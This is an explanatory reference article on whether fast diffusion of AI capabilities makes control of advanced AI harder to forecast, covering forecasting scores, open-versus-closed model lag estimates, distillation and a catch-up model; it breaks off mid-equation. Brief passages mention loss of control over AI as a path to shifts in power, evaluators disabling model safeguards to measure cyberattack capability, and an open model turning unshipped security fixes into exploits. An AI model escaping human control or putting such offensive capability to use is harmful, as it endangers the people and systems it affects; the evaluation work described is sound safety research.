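# Does faster diffusion of AI capabilities make it harder to forecast who will control advanced AI?

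## What does it mean to say that fast diffusion makes control harder to forecast?

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable AI systems. The frontier is the set of best systems at a given time, and diffusion is the spread of a capability from the developer that had it first to other developers and users. AI capabilities diffuse fast enough that a lead at the frontier now tends to last months rather than years. Governments and firms want to know who will control advanced AI, and analysts disagree about whether fast diffusion makes this harder or easier to forecast.

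The argument that fast diffusion makes control harder to forecast starts with shorter leads. If leads last for years, a forecaster can predict a lot from who is ahead today. Once they last only months, several developers are close enough that one good training run, or one change in export rules, can reorder them. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026), a study of public rankings of language models, finds that the field near the top has become more crowded. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, points to a performance gap between US and Chinese systems that fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months, and concludes that no lead in AI is durable. The number of contenders may also grow. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, a 2018 article on military uses of AI, argued that if commercial firms kept driving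 the technology, it would reach armed forces around the world quickly and narrow the gaps between many states, not only between the two largest. In its strongest form, the claim is that fast diffusion adds plausible winners and allows smaller accidents to decide the outcome, so even a forecaster with excellent information has to spread her probability more thinly.

Someone making the opposing argument can accept nearly all of this and still hold that control depends less on who is first than on how far behind everyone else is. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI might give its owner a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough for world domination) over rivals who have only today's AI, but perhaps not over rivals whose systems are slightly behind. If followers keep arriving within months, futures in which one winner takes everything are ruled out, and the remaining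 futures are fairly alike, with several states and firms holding comparable systems. A forecaster could then say with some confidence that next year's leader will not rule the others, even without being able to name that leader. On this view, control is harder to forecast when diffusion is slow, because it depends on which developer crosses some threshold first and on what that developer does with a long, undisturbed lead.

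### What spreads, and how fast

"Diffusion" is used for several processes. Diffusion between developers happens when one developer learns from another how to build a system of a given capability, for example from published methods or by training its own model on the rival's outputs. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes this from the follower's own research, which can also close a gap. Access spreads when a developer releases an open-weight model. The developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run and modify the model without knowing how to build one. Adoption comes later still, when a firm, a ministry or an army puts the capability to use. Some writers call adoption diffusion too, including in a Noema article that uses the word for uptake by firms, schools and government bureaucracies.

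The aircraft carrier is the standard example of these processes happening in different countries. According to *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, the British Navy invented the carrier in 1918. But it was the best in the world at using battleships, and it at first imagined carriers as a source of spotter planes for them. Britain's rivals could soon build carriers too, and the adoption that mattered for power was by the Japanese and American navies, which used carriers as mobile airfields and changed naval warfare.

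Open weights would widen the gap between these speeds. Publishing a model's weights gives a finance ministry and a start-up access on the same day, but the ministry may need years to reorganise its work around the model, and access doesn't teach either of them to build the next one. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with senior national security figures, reports a similar point about armed forces from Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy. He said that the military impact of AI depends mainly on assimilation, and compared an army that cannot absorb the technology to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. So evidence that laboratories copy each other within months does not show that power spreads as quickly.

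### Three measures of a lead

People often say that one country is "six months ahead" without saying what they are measuring. Three of the quantities Gan distinguishes matter for forecasting. The capability gap is the difference between the leader's and the follower's capabilities at one date, measured on some scale. The calendar lag is the time since the leader had the follower's current capabilities. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to match the leader if the leader stopped advancing.

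If a leader scores 100 on some index and has been gaining 2 points a month, a follower at 88 has a capability gap of 12 points and a calendar lag of six months, because the leader passed 88 six months ago. Neither number determines the catch-up time, which depends on how fast the follower moves as less is left to copy, and which can be longer than the calendar lag. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a follower with a calendar lag of six months needs twelve months to reach a halted leader, because about four fifths of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion, which fades as the gap closes. Gan took the six and twelve months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so they are judgments rather than measurements.

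### Four things to forecast

The control outcome is who ends up able to direct the most capable AI systems and set terms for others. It could be one state or firm, a few, many, or no human actor.

The literature has no common definition of control. In Gan's model, two countries divide control into shares that add up to one. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) presents eight scenarios for the world order after artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans on a wide variety of tasks. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, examines how AGI would change the power of the United States and China. It argues that building AGI first would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and influence. It also treats loss of control over the AI as a separate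 way for the balance of power to change. Forecasters who disagree about "control" may therefore be answering different questions.

It helps to split the matter into four targets:

- The identity of the leader: which firm or country has the most capable systems at a given date.
- The size of the lead, on one of the three measures above.
- Whether anyone gains lasting dominance. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes this as a point after which the leading actor can maintain and consolidate its advantage indefinitely.
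- What governments do: race, hold back, sabotage a rival's programme, sign an agreement.

Government behaviour needs separate treatment because it does not follow automatically from the other three. Pruet and colleagues note that a state is less likely to strike first if it believes it has time to respond to a rival's advance, so beliefs about the lead matter as well as the lead itself. It is also unclear whether uncertainty makes governments more cautious or more likely to escalate. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* raises the possibility that the risks of AI make decision-makers more cautious, whereas most writing on the subject expects escalation.

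The four targets can differ greatly in how predictable they are, even though they concern the same events. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2024) notes that predicting whether someone will have a child and predicting when they will have one involve different amounts of irreducible error. The same is probably true of predicting whether anyone will dominate and predicting who will be ahead in March 2029.

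### What counts as harder

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster gets her best expected score by giving her honest best estimate.

"Harder to forecast" can mean that the best score a calibrated forecaster can expect gets worse. A forecaster is calibrated if the events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability she gives. Her score is the square of how far her forecast is from the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If she can only say 50%, she is off by 0.5 whatever happens and scores 0.25. If she can say 90%, then nine times in ten she is off by 0.1 and scores 0.01, and one time in ten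 she is off by 0.9 and scores 0.81, for an average of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. In general, a calibrated forecast of q has an expected score of q(1 − q), which is largest at 50%.

The two arguments from the start of the section are compatible. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that fast diffusion lowers the probability that today's leader will still lead in three years from 90% to 50%, and the probability that anyone will gain lasting dominance from 50% to 10%. The expected score worsens from 0.09 to 0.25 for forecasts of the leader and improves from 0.25 to 0.09 for forecasts of dominance. Reporting only one of these results would be accurate but would mislead readers about the overall effect.

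Scores on yes-or-no questions can mislead when the number of rivals changes. With ten equally placed firms, the right answer to "will firm A lead?" is 10%. Its expected score is 0.09, as good as that of the confident forecaster above, although nobody has any idea who will lead. Adding up the squared errors for every firm fixes this. The expected total is then 0.5 for two evenly matched firms and 0.9 for ten, which matches the intuition that the ten-firm race is harder to forecast.

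### Unpredictable, or badly predicted

A forecaster can score poorly because she is miscalibrated or because the events are hard to predict. Suppose she gives probability p to events that happen with frequency q. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives her expected score as (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term measures her miscalibration and is zero if she is perfectly calibrated, while the second remains however well calibrated she is. Someone who says 50% about events that happen 90% of the time scores 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, the same as a flawless forecaster scores on coin flips. The average score alone is therefore not enough to tell these two forecasters apart.

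Good calibration does not show that an outcome is unpredictable in itself, either. *Calibeating* (2022) gives the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 50% every day. She is calibrated, and her Brier score is 0.25 (lower is better). Another has noticed the pattern, says 100% and 0% on alternate days, and scores 0. The first forecaster lacked information that made the rain predictable. Yan and Rahal argue more generally that a claim of unpredictability is always relative to the information somebody has, and that nobody can be sure all the removable error is gone. None of the experts Pruet and colleagues interviewed expressed confidence in being able to predict how AI will change international security. Their pessimism reflects the state of knowledge in early 2026 and is only weak evidence that the outcome is unpredictable in itself.

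Some outcomes seem largely unpredictable, however good the model. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) contrast the return of a comet, which better models can predict more precisely, with the roll of a die, for which even a perfect forecast gives only a probability. They then used an unusually large dataset to try to predict how widely posts would spread on Twitter. Their best models explained less than half of the variation.

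Their approach also suggests how faster diffusion could make control harder to forecast. They treat success as skill plus luck, and ask what share of the variation remains once skill is known. Suppose the differences in skill between AI developers have a variance of 4 and luck has a variance of 1. Luck then accounts for a fifth of the variation in results. If weaker developers catch up and the skill variance shrinks to 1, luck accounts for half, and no amount of research into the developers can reduce that share. The ranking is then inherently less predictable. The size of the differences between developers is no harder to predict, because the variance of luck, which a forecaster cannot foresee, is still 1. But if rivals copy each other's lucky breakthroughs as readily as everything else, the variance of luck shrinks too, and the ranking need not become harder to predict.

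### Harder than what?

The claim is that control is harder to forecast than it would be if capabilities spread more slowly and other things were equal. Nobody can observe that world directly, but policy can move the actual world towards it. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a repost of an essay by Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman, names export controls as one way the United States can make catching up harder or easier.

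The effect of fast diffusion is hard to isolate because it tends to come with fast progress at the frontier, which makes forecasting harder by itself. If capability grows twice as fast, a three-year forecast has to account for twice as much new capability, even if rivals copy each other no faster than before. According to the summary of their essay in Observatorio Global's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Sullivan and Feldman ask separately whether progress will accelerate towards superintelligence and whether breakthroughs will be easy to replicate.

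The way a lead is measured can blur this distinction. In the earlier example, the leader gains 2 points a month and the follower is six months behind, so the gap is 12 points. If the leader speeds up to 4 points a month and the calendar lag stays at six months, the gap grows to 24 points, and diffusion appears to have slowed. If the calendar lag also falls to three months, the gap is still 12 points, as if nothing had changed.

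There is a reason to expect rapid AI progress and fast diffusion to occur together. In Gan's model, diffusion closes a fixed share of the capability gap each month, so a leader who pulls away faster leaves the follower more to copy. But progress can also be rapid without fast diffusion. *Against racing to AGI* considers the case in which AI systems find better algorithms for training their successors; if the gains do not soon diminish, progress could be fast and leads substantial. Evidence that AI has become harder to forecast during years of rapid progress is therefore not enough to show that diffusion is the cause.

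## How long does an AI lead last, and is it getting shorter?

AI leads are short. Most estimates from 2025 and 2026 put the best open-weight or Chinese models three to eight months behind the best closed American ones. The evidence that leads are still shrinking is much weaker, and some evidence suggests they are growing. This matters because the argument that fast diffusion makes control harder to forecast depends on leads being both short and getting shorter.

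These estimates compare either open-weight models with closed ones or Chinese models with American ones. In 2026 the two comparisons are nearly the same, because Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. For example, Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, ranked highest among both Chinese and open-weight models in the scores published in May 2026 by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

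Leads among the top American firms are even shorter. On the same scores, Google took the lead with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and OpenAI passed it 23 days later with GPT-5.2. Google retook the lead on 19 February with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI passed it again two weeks later. In each of the last three changes, the new leader was ahead by about a point or less, well within the uncertainty of the scores.

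### Matching scores and fitting curves

The direct way to estimate a calendar lag is to find when the leader first reached the follower's score on a test both have taken. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does this with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51. The lag is the 3.4 months between its release and the earlier release of GPT-5.4, the first closed model to score at least 51.

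Benchmark scores are noisy, so the measured lag depends on how close two models must be to count as level. Epoch AI compares models on its own composite score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It re-estimated the scores many times from resampled benchmark results and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. This rule favors the open model and gives an average lag of four months. Epoch notes that the lag would be six months if the open model's estimated score had to be strictly higher.

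Kimi K2.6 shows how much the measured lag depends on the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so on a strict comparison the lag was at least five months. A simplified version of Epoch's rule counts models within three points of each other as level. Under that rule, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 no longer count as better than Kimi K2.6. The earliest model that does is Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, so the lag falls to two and a half months.

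The other method is to fit trend lines to AI capabilities over time. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) starts from a statistical model that psychologists use to mark exams. Each AI model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI estimated the capability of 35 models from 16 benchmarks, then fitted one trend line to the best American models and another to the best Chinese ones. The horizontal distance between the lines gives the lead in time, which was about eight months in CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model from April 2026.

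Under the exam model, 200 extra points on CAISI's scale multiply the odds of solving a task by about three. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are roughly 13 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

A fitted line draws on many models, so one unusual release doesn't move it much. But it is also slow to show a change. If Chinese developers sped up two months ago, a line fitted to all their releases would barely change.

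### Why one model can be two months behind and eight months behind

Developers release models at intervals, so the lag depends on the day someone measures it. Suppose a hypothetical follower releases a model every four months, and each one matches where the frontier was three months earlier. The lag is three months on release day and grows to seven months just before the next release, which brings it back to three. An analyst who measures only on release days will report a lag of three months, while one who averages over all days will report five. yaroslavvb measures on release days and Epoch AI averages over days, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

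The choice of test matters even more. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. But DeepSeek's own technical paper put the model three to six months behind, according to *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of five months on short tasks and a longer one on simulated attacks against whole networks. CAISI's estimate of eight months is at the top of the range.

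CAISI's results show that the disagreement comes from the difference between public and private benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On public competition maths problems, DeepSeek led 97% to 92%. But on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, DeepSeek scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On a partly private test of abstract reasoning, DeepSeek scored 46% and Opus 4.6 scored 63%. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it didn't pick them because DeepSeek did badly on them.

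The most likely explanation is that developers tune their models to public tests. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively than developers of closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared public benchmarks with a separate set of private ones and found that the public ones understated the lag by almost a factor of two. GLM-5.2 fits the pattern. Z.ai placed it roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test that Z.ai could not have trained on.

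Easy tests also hide differences between models. On one of CAISI's maths benchmarks, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and the much smaller GPT-5.4 mini all scored between 93% and 96%. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 3 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on the competition maths problems but 34 points behind on PortBench, so a single percentage means little without the test it comes from. The same caution applies to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, which gave the gap in October as around 3 percent, the lowest on record.

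Some errors make followers look worse than they are. Outside testers often run open-weight models through third-party hosting companies, and *How far behind are open models?* warns that faulty hosting may inflate the gap. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud servers it set up itself, and checked for faults by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. Prompts also affect results, and GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on maths without the prompt Z.ai recommends. UK AISI didn't try to tune its set-up for open-weight models, and thinks it probably underestimates them slightly. Closed laboratories sometimes hold back their best models, which can make the gap look smaller because public comparisons can't include them.

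The private tests deserve more weight because they better measure what a model can do on work it hasn't seen before. That favours the longer estimates of the lead, which are about six to eight months for general ability.

### Is the lag shrinking?

Closed models' lead over open ones has shrunk over the longer run. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V2, an open model, caught up about 14 months later. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a different benchmark called WeirdML, also finds that an open model took more than a year to catch up. The gap closed for a time in 2024, when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model on Epoch's index. OpenAI reopened it that September with its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. DeepSeek-R1, the first strong open reasoning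 model, followed four months later. By December 2025, the gap had narrowed over two years to between four and eight months, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

Estimates since then have disagreed. The table's most recent figures come from *Open-weight models*, a page collecting Epoch AI's research on the subject.

| Source | What it compares | Models or period | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
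| Epoch AI | Open and closed, general ability | January 2023 to October 2025 | Matching scores | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed, general ability | January to May 2026 | Matching scores, averaged over days | 4 months (6 on the strict rule) |
| UK AISI | Open and closed, cyber | Open models from January to September 2025 | Matching scores | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI | Open and closed, cyber | Open models from April and June 2026 | Matching scores | 4 to 7 months |
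| CAISI | Chinese and American, general ability | To April 2026 | Fitted trend lines | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models | June 2026 | Nearest earlier model | 6 months general, 4 months cyber |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed, cyber | October 2026 | Matching scores | 6 to 7 months |

The increase in Epoch's estimate from 3.5 months to four is too small to show a trend, because four is well within the first estimate's 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch also changed its method, averaging over levels of capability in 2025 and over days in 2026. The drop in CAISI's estimate from eight months to six isn't evidence of a trend either, because one figure comes from fitted lines and the other from matching a single model.

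UK AISI's figures are the best evidence that the lag has kept shrinking, because one institute measured both periods. But the 2025 figure comes from internal tests that it hasn't published in detail, the two ranges overlap, and the 2026 figure is based on two models. Those models matched closed systems from before April 2026. That month, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that UK AISI has recorded, and the institute warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat them. Epoch's October figure, for GLM-5.3, is at the long end of UK AISI's range. Epoch used its own cyber index, so this doesn't show that the lag grew over the summer, but it also doesn't support the idea that the lag was still shrinking.

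About six months is a fair central estimate of the lag for China's best models, though here too analysts disagree about whether it is growing or shrinking. CFR says estimates of roughly seven months are consistent with DeepSeek's own, and that the actual gap may be widening. By late November 2026 there were more reasons to expect a longer lag. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, Mozilla had estimated in September that open-weight models were three to six months behind, and tighter limits on renting advanced chips and on learning from rivals' models could stretch this to nine. Z.ai had reportedly postponed releases because it had lost access to chips. The top Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. This 18-point difference isn't comparable with earlier ones because Artificial Analysis had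 recently changed its tests in a way that hurt Chinese models somewhat. The nine-month lag is a projection that has not yet been confirmed by measurement.

The lag may seem to be shrinking partly because of how people talk about it. Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones, while commentators kept describing China as catching up. A follower that stays six months behind a fast-moving leader can look as if it is gaining to someone watching new releases, because it keeps reaching levels that were remarkable six months earlier.

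The lag therefore seems to have fallen from more than a year to a few months by early 2025, and to have fluctuated since. A forecaster would do better to assume a lag of about six months, with a plausible range of perhaps three to nine, than to assume it will keep falling towards zero.

### A similar lag can hide a larger gap

The capability gap is roughly the lag multiplied by how fast the frontier moved during that time. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year until the spring of 2024, and has risen by about 15 a year since. A follower three months behind at the older speed is 8 × 3/12 = 2 points behind. A follower four months behind at the newer speed is 15 × 4/12 = 5 points behind. The lag has grown by a third, and the gap is two and a half times as large. The gap would have grown slightly even if the lag had shrunk from six months to four, since six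 months at the older speed is only 4 points.

Epoch directly measured an average gap of 8 points in early 2026, rather than 5, with a 90% confidence interval from 7 to 11. Eight points is about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Most of the discrepancy probably comes from the generous rule for ties, which counts a follower as caught up when it is still a few points behind. Under the strict rule the lag is six months, which implies a gap of 15 × 6/12 = 7.5 points, close to Epoch's measurement.

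It is less certain that the gap has widened. Epoch estimated a gap of 7 points for 2023 to 2025, but with a confidence interval of 0 to 14, so the older gap could have been much smaller or much larger than today's.

UK AISI cares about the lag in months because that is how long defenders have to fix their systems before anyone can download a model with today's best hacking ability. Someone who wants to know what only the leader can do needs the capability gap. Neither number measures how capable the follower is in absolute terms. For example, Epoch places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber, yet the model turned security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each.

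### The case of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model debuted in third place on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that Kimi K3 had overturned the conventional view that Chinese models lag by six to eight months. The headline of *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* (Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce), which reports his argument, put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

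That figure is hard to reproduce even from the index that inspired it. Claude Fable 5 was already on the index on 17 June, when yaroslavvb collected the scores, and Kimi K3 scored lower a month later. The lag, measured as the time taken to match Claude Fable 5's score, is therefore at least four weeks.

A week after Kimi K3's launch, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model was well below the frontier at cyberattacks. One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which is running code of the attacker's choice on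 the target, while the best models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

The institutes also tested the models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models had done so in six and seven. Kimi K3 was therefore a real advance for open-weight models, and it could sometimes break into a small, badly defended network without help.

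These results are preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes could run only some of their tests, and their overall cyber score for it comes from ExploitBench alone. They also switched off some of the safeguards on the American models to measure the most those models can do, and the public versions would refuse some of the work. The results don't contradict the launch ranking, which covers a broader range of tasks, but a forecaster who had taken third place to mean near-parity everywhere would have been wrong about a capability that governments care about a great deal. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated that the model as a whole was at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. He thought this was fewer months than before, but added that "the months are denser now", so a shorter lag need not mean a smaller gap in capability.

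By mid-September Kimi K3 had fallen to ninth because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models that ranked above it. When many models have similar scores, a few points can move a model several places. A launch ranking shows a follower when it is closest to the leader, just as the lag in the invented example above was shortest on release day. Fedasiuk's conclusion and the September ranking each reflect one moment in a single release cycle, so neither is a good guide to the average lag.

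### How capabilities spread

Publication is the most visible way that AI capabilities spread. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper, and any developer could use it. Rivals can also learn from products. Once OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked, other developers knew the approach was worth funding. Staff who change employers bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed.

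Open weights let a developer build on an existing model instead of training one from scratch. In January 2025, DeepSeek took an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, trained it further on the outputs of DeepSeek's own stronger model, R1, and published the result. Training on another model's outputs is called distillation, and it is uncontroversial when developers use their own models' outputs, as DeepSeek did here.

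Distillation from a rival's model is more contentious. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency said that Chinese developers had used it to extract capabilities from advanced American models. Tom's Hardware reports that many people believe distillation explains much of China's recent progress, but that several leading Chinese laboratories deny it.

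The models' performance offers only indirect evidence of distillation. Kimi K3 was strong on general benchmarks and weak on the hardest cyberattacks, and The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the unevenness. Clark (2026) observes in *Import AI 465* that open-weight models can look strong on the surface but sometimes generalise less well than closed ones. A model that learned largely by imitation might well have this profile, but so might one whose developer had tuned it to public tests.

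A developer can also catch up because reaching a given level of capability takes less computing over time. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 computing operations to train GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, scored 7 points higher on Epoch's index with about a sixth as many. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, came within 2 points of GPT-5 with perhaps a tenth of the computing, although Epoch marks its figure for GPT-5 as speculative. Epoch also found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. These comparisons can overstate the follower's efficiency. If its model learned from a rival's outputs, the count leaves out the computing that the rival used to train its own model.

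Theft would be the fastest channel. Someone who stole a closed model's weights would have its full capability that day, if they had the hardware to run it. They could also use the model privately without submitting it to a benchmark, so the lag estimates above would not reflect the theft.

Nobody has measured how much each channel contributes. Gan's scenario gives diffusion a single share of the follower's progress and doesn't divide it among the channels. thezvi thought Kimi K3 was closer to the frontier in post-training, the later stage in which a developer refines a model with examples and feedback, than in pre-training, the first and largest stage. That is a hint that developers can copy refinements from a rival's outputs but still need their own chips for the rest.

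In autumn 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at about the time that American laboratories were strengthening their defences against distillation. Because these changes came together, it will be hard to say which was responsible if the lag grows to nine months. If the lag stays near six months, that would be better evidence, since it would suggest that Chinese developers depend less on rented chips and distillation than the US government assumes, and more on cheaper training and their own research.

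## What does a simple model of catching up predict?

In a simple model of two rivals, faster diffusion makes it harder to forecast who leads but easier to forecast how large the lead is. One rival does research faster, whichever is behind copies from the leader, and luck changes the gap between them. The result about the size of the lead holds under most changes to the assumptions, but the result about who leads could disappear if faster diffusion also changed how hard the rivals work or how much of their luck is common to both.

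The starting point is Gan's model of a leader and a follower, which has no luck in it.

### Catching up with a leader that stops

The follower in Gan's model advances through its own research, at speed a, and through diffusion, which closes a share δ of the remaining gap G each month. Its total speed is therefore a + δG. Here, one unit of G is the progress the leader normally makes in a month. If δ is 0.1, a follower 6 units behind gains 0.6 units a month from diffusion, and a follower 2 units behind gains only 0.2.

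Suppose the leader halts. The gap now shrinks at the follower's speed, and a small stretch dG takes dG/(a + δG) months to cross. Adding up these times from the present gap down to zero gives the catch-up time:

T* = ln(1 + δG/a)/δ

The raw lead, G/(a + δG), is the time the follower would need to catch up if it kept its current speed. For a follower that has been keeping pace with the leader, this equals the calendar lag. Catching up actually takes longer because the follower slows down as less is left to copy. Near the end, it has to rely almost entirely on its own research.

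At constant speeds, the six-month lag and twelve-month catch-up time in Gan's scenario imply that δ is about 0.13 and a is about 0.2. Before the halt, the follower gains 0.8 units a month from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research, which together match the leader's speed of 1. Three months after the halt, the gap has fallen from 6 units to 3.5. After six months, a follower that kept its original speed would have caught up, but this one is still 1.9 units behind and moving at less than half that speed. It needs another six months to close the remaining gap.

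(Gan's main calibration has δ at 0.106 rather than 0.13. There, both sides' research speeds up over time, because their computing capacity doubles every six months and better AI makes research more productive.)

The ratio of catch-up time to raw lead depends only on how much of the follower's progress comes from copying. If u = δG/a is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt, the catch-up time is (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u times the raw lead. This multiple is 1 if the follower copies nothing, and 2 if u is about 3.9.

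Two followers with the same lag can therefore take very different amounts of time to catch a leader that halts. Gan keeps the lag at six months and varies how much of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion rather than its own research. When diffusion supplies 81% of that progress, the follower needs 12 months to catch the halted leader. It needs 9.1 months at 61%, 7.6 at 41%, and 6 without diffusion. So knowing that Chinese models lag American ones by about six months is not enough to tell how long American developers could stop and stay ahead.

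The scenario's lag and catch-up time are judgments from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the raw American lead at about four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. Gan uses these estimates to calculate the share of progress that must come from diffusion. With a twelve-month catch-up and constant speeds, the share is 94% for a lag of four months, 80% for six and 58% for eight. Because the catch-up estimate already assumes that Chinese developers depend on copying, these shares are not independent evidence that they do.

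### A leader that keeps moving

If the leader advances at speed ν, the gap changes at the rate ν − a − δG. A wide gap shrinks, because diffusion gives the follower more than the leader's faster research takes away, and a narrow gap grows. The two effects balance at the resting gap:

G* = (ν − a)/δ

In the constant-speed example, the resting gap is (1 − 0.2)/0.13, or 6 units, so the follower stays six months behind as long as both continue. If the leader dropped to half speed, the gap would shrink towards 2.2 units, but the follower would not overtake unless the leader's speed fell below that of the follower's own research. At a tenth of its normal speed, the leader would lose its lead after about 16 months.

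In Gan's full calibration, the leader can stay ahead indefinitely by using about 0.9% of its computing for capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. This small share is enough because the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed, and research speed grows only with the square root of computing. If the leader uses 0.5% for capability research and 25% for safety, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

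Faster diffusion reduces the resting gap and the catch-up time in the same proportion. Substituting the resting gap into the formula for T* gives ln(ν/a)/δ, so doubling δ halves both. If rivals copy twice as fast, the leader can pause for only half as long before they catch up.

These long-run effects take time to appear. Suppose restrictions on distillation halved δ in the constant-speed example. On the first day, the gap would still be 6 units, and the catch-up time would rise from 12 months to about 16 (14.9 in Gan's full model). The gap would then grow towards 12 units, reaching only 7.1 after three months and 9.3 after a year. A lag that barely changes in the first few months after new restrictions is therefore weak evidence that they have failed.

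In this scenario, restricting the follower's own research, for example by limiting its access to chips, delays catching up about as much as restricting diffusion does. Gan calculates that a 10% cut in either adds about 0.6 months to the catch-up time. Small cuts to either are equally effective when the catch-up time is exactly twice the raw lead. If copying matters more than it does at that point, restricting diffusion adds more time.

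If luck played no part, forecasting the leader would be easy at any speed of diffusion. The side with faster research would lead, and the gap would settle at G*. This prediction doesn't fit the repeated changes of lead between Google and OpenAI.

### Adding luck

The following extension is this reference's own illustration and not a result of Gan's. It adds random shocks to the gap:

dG = (v − δG)dt + σdW

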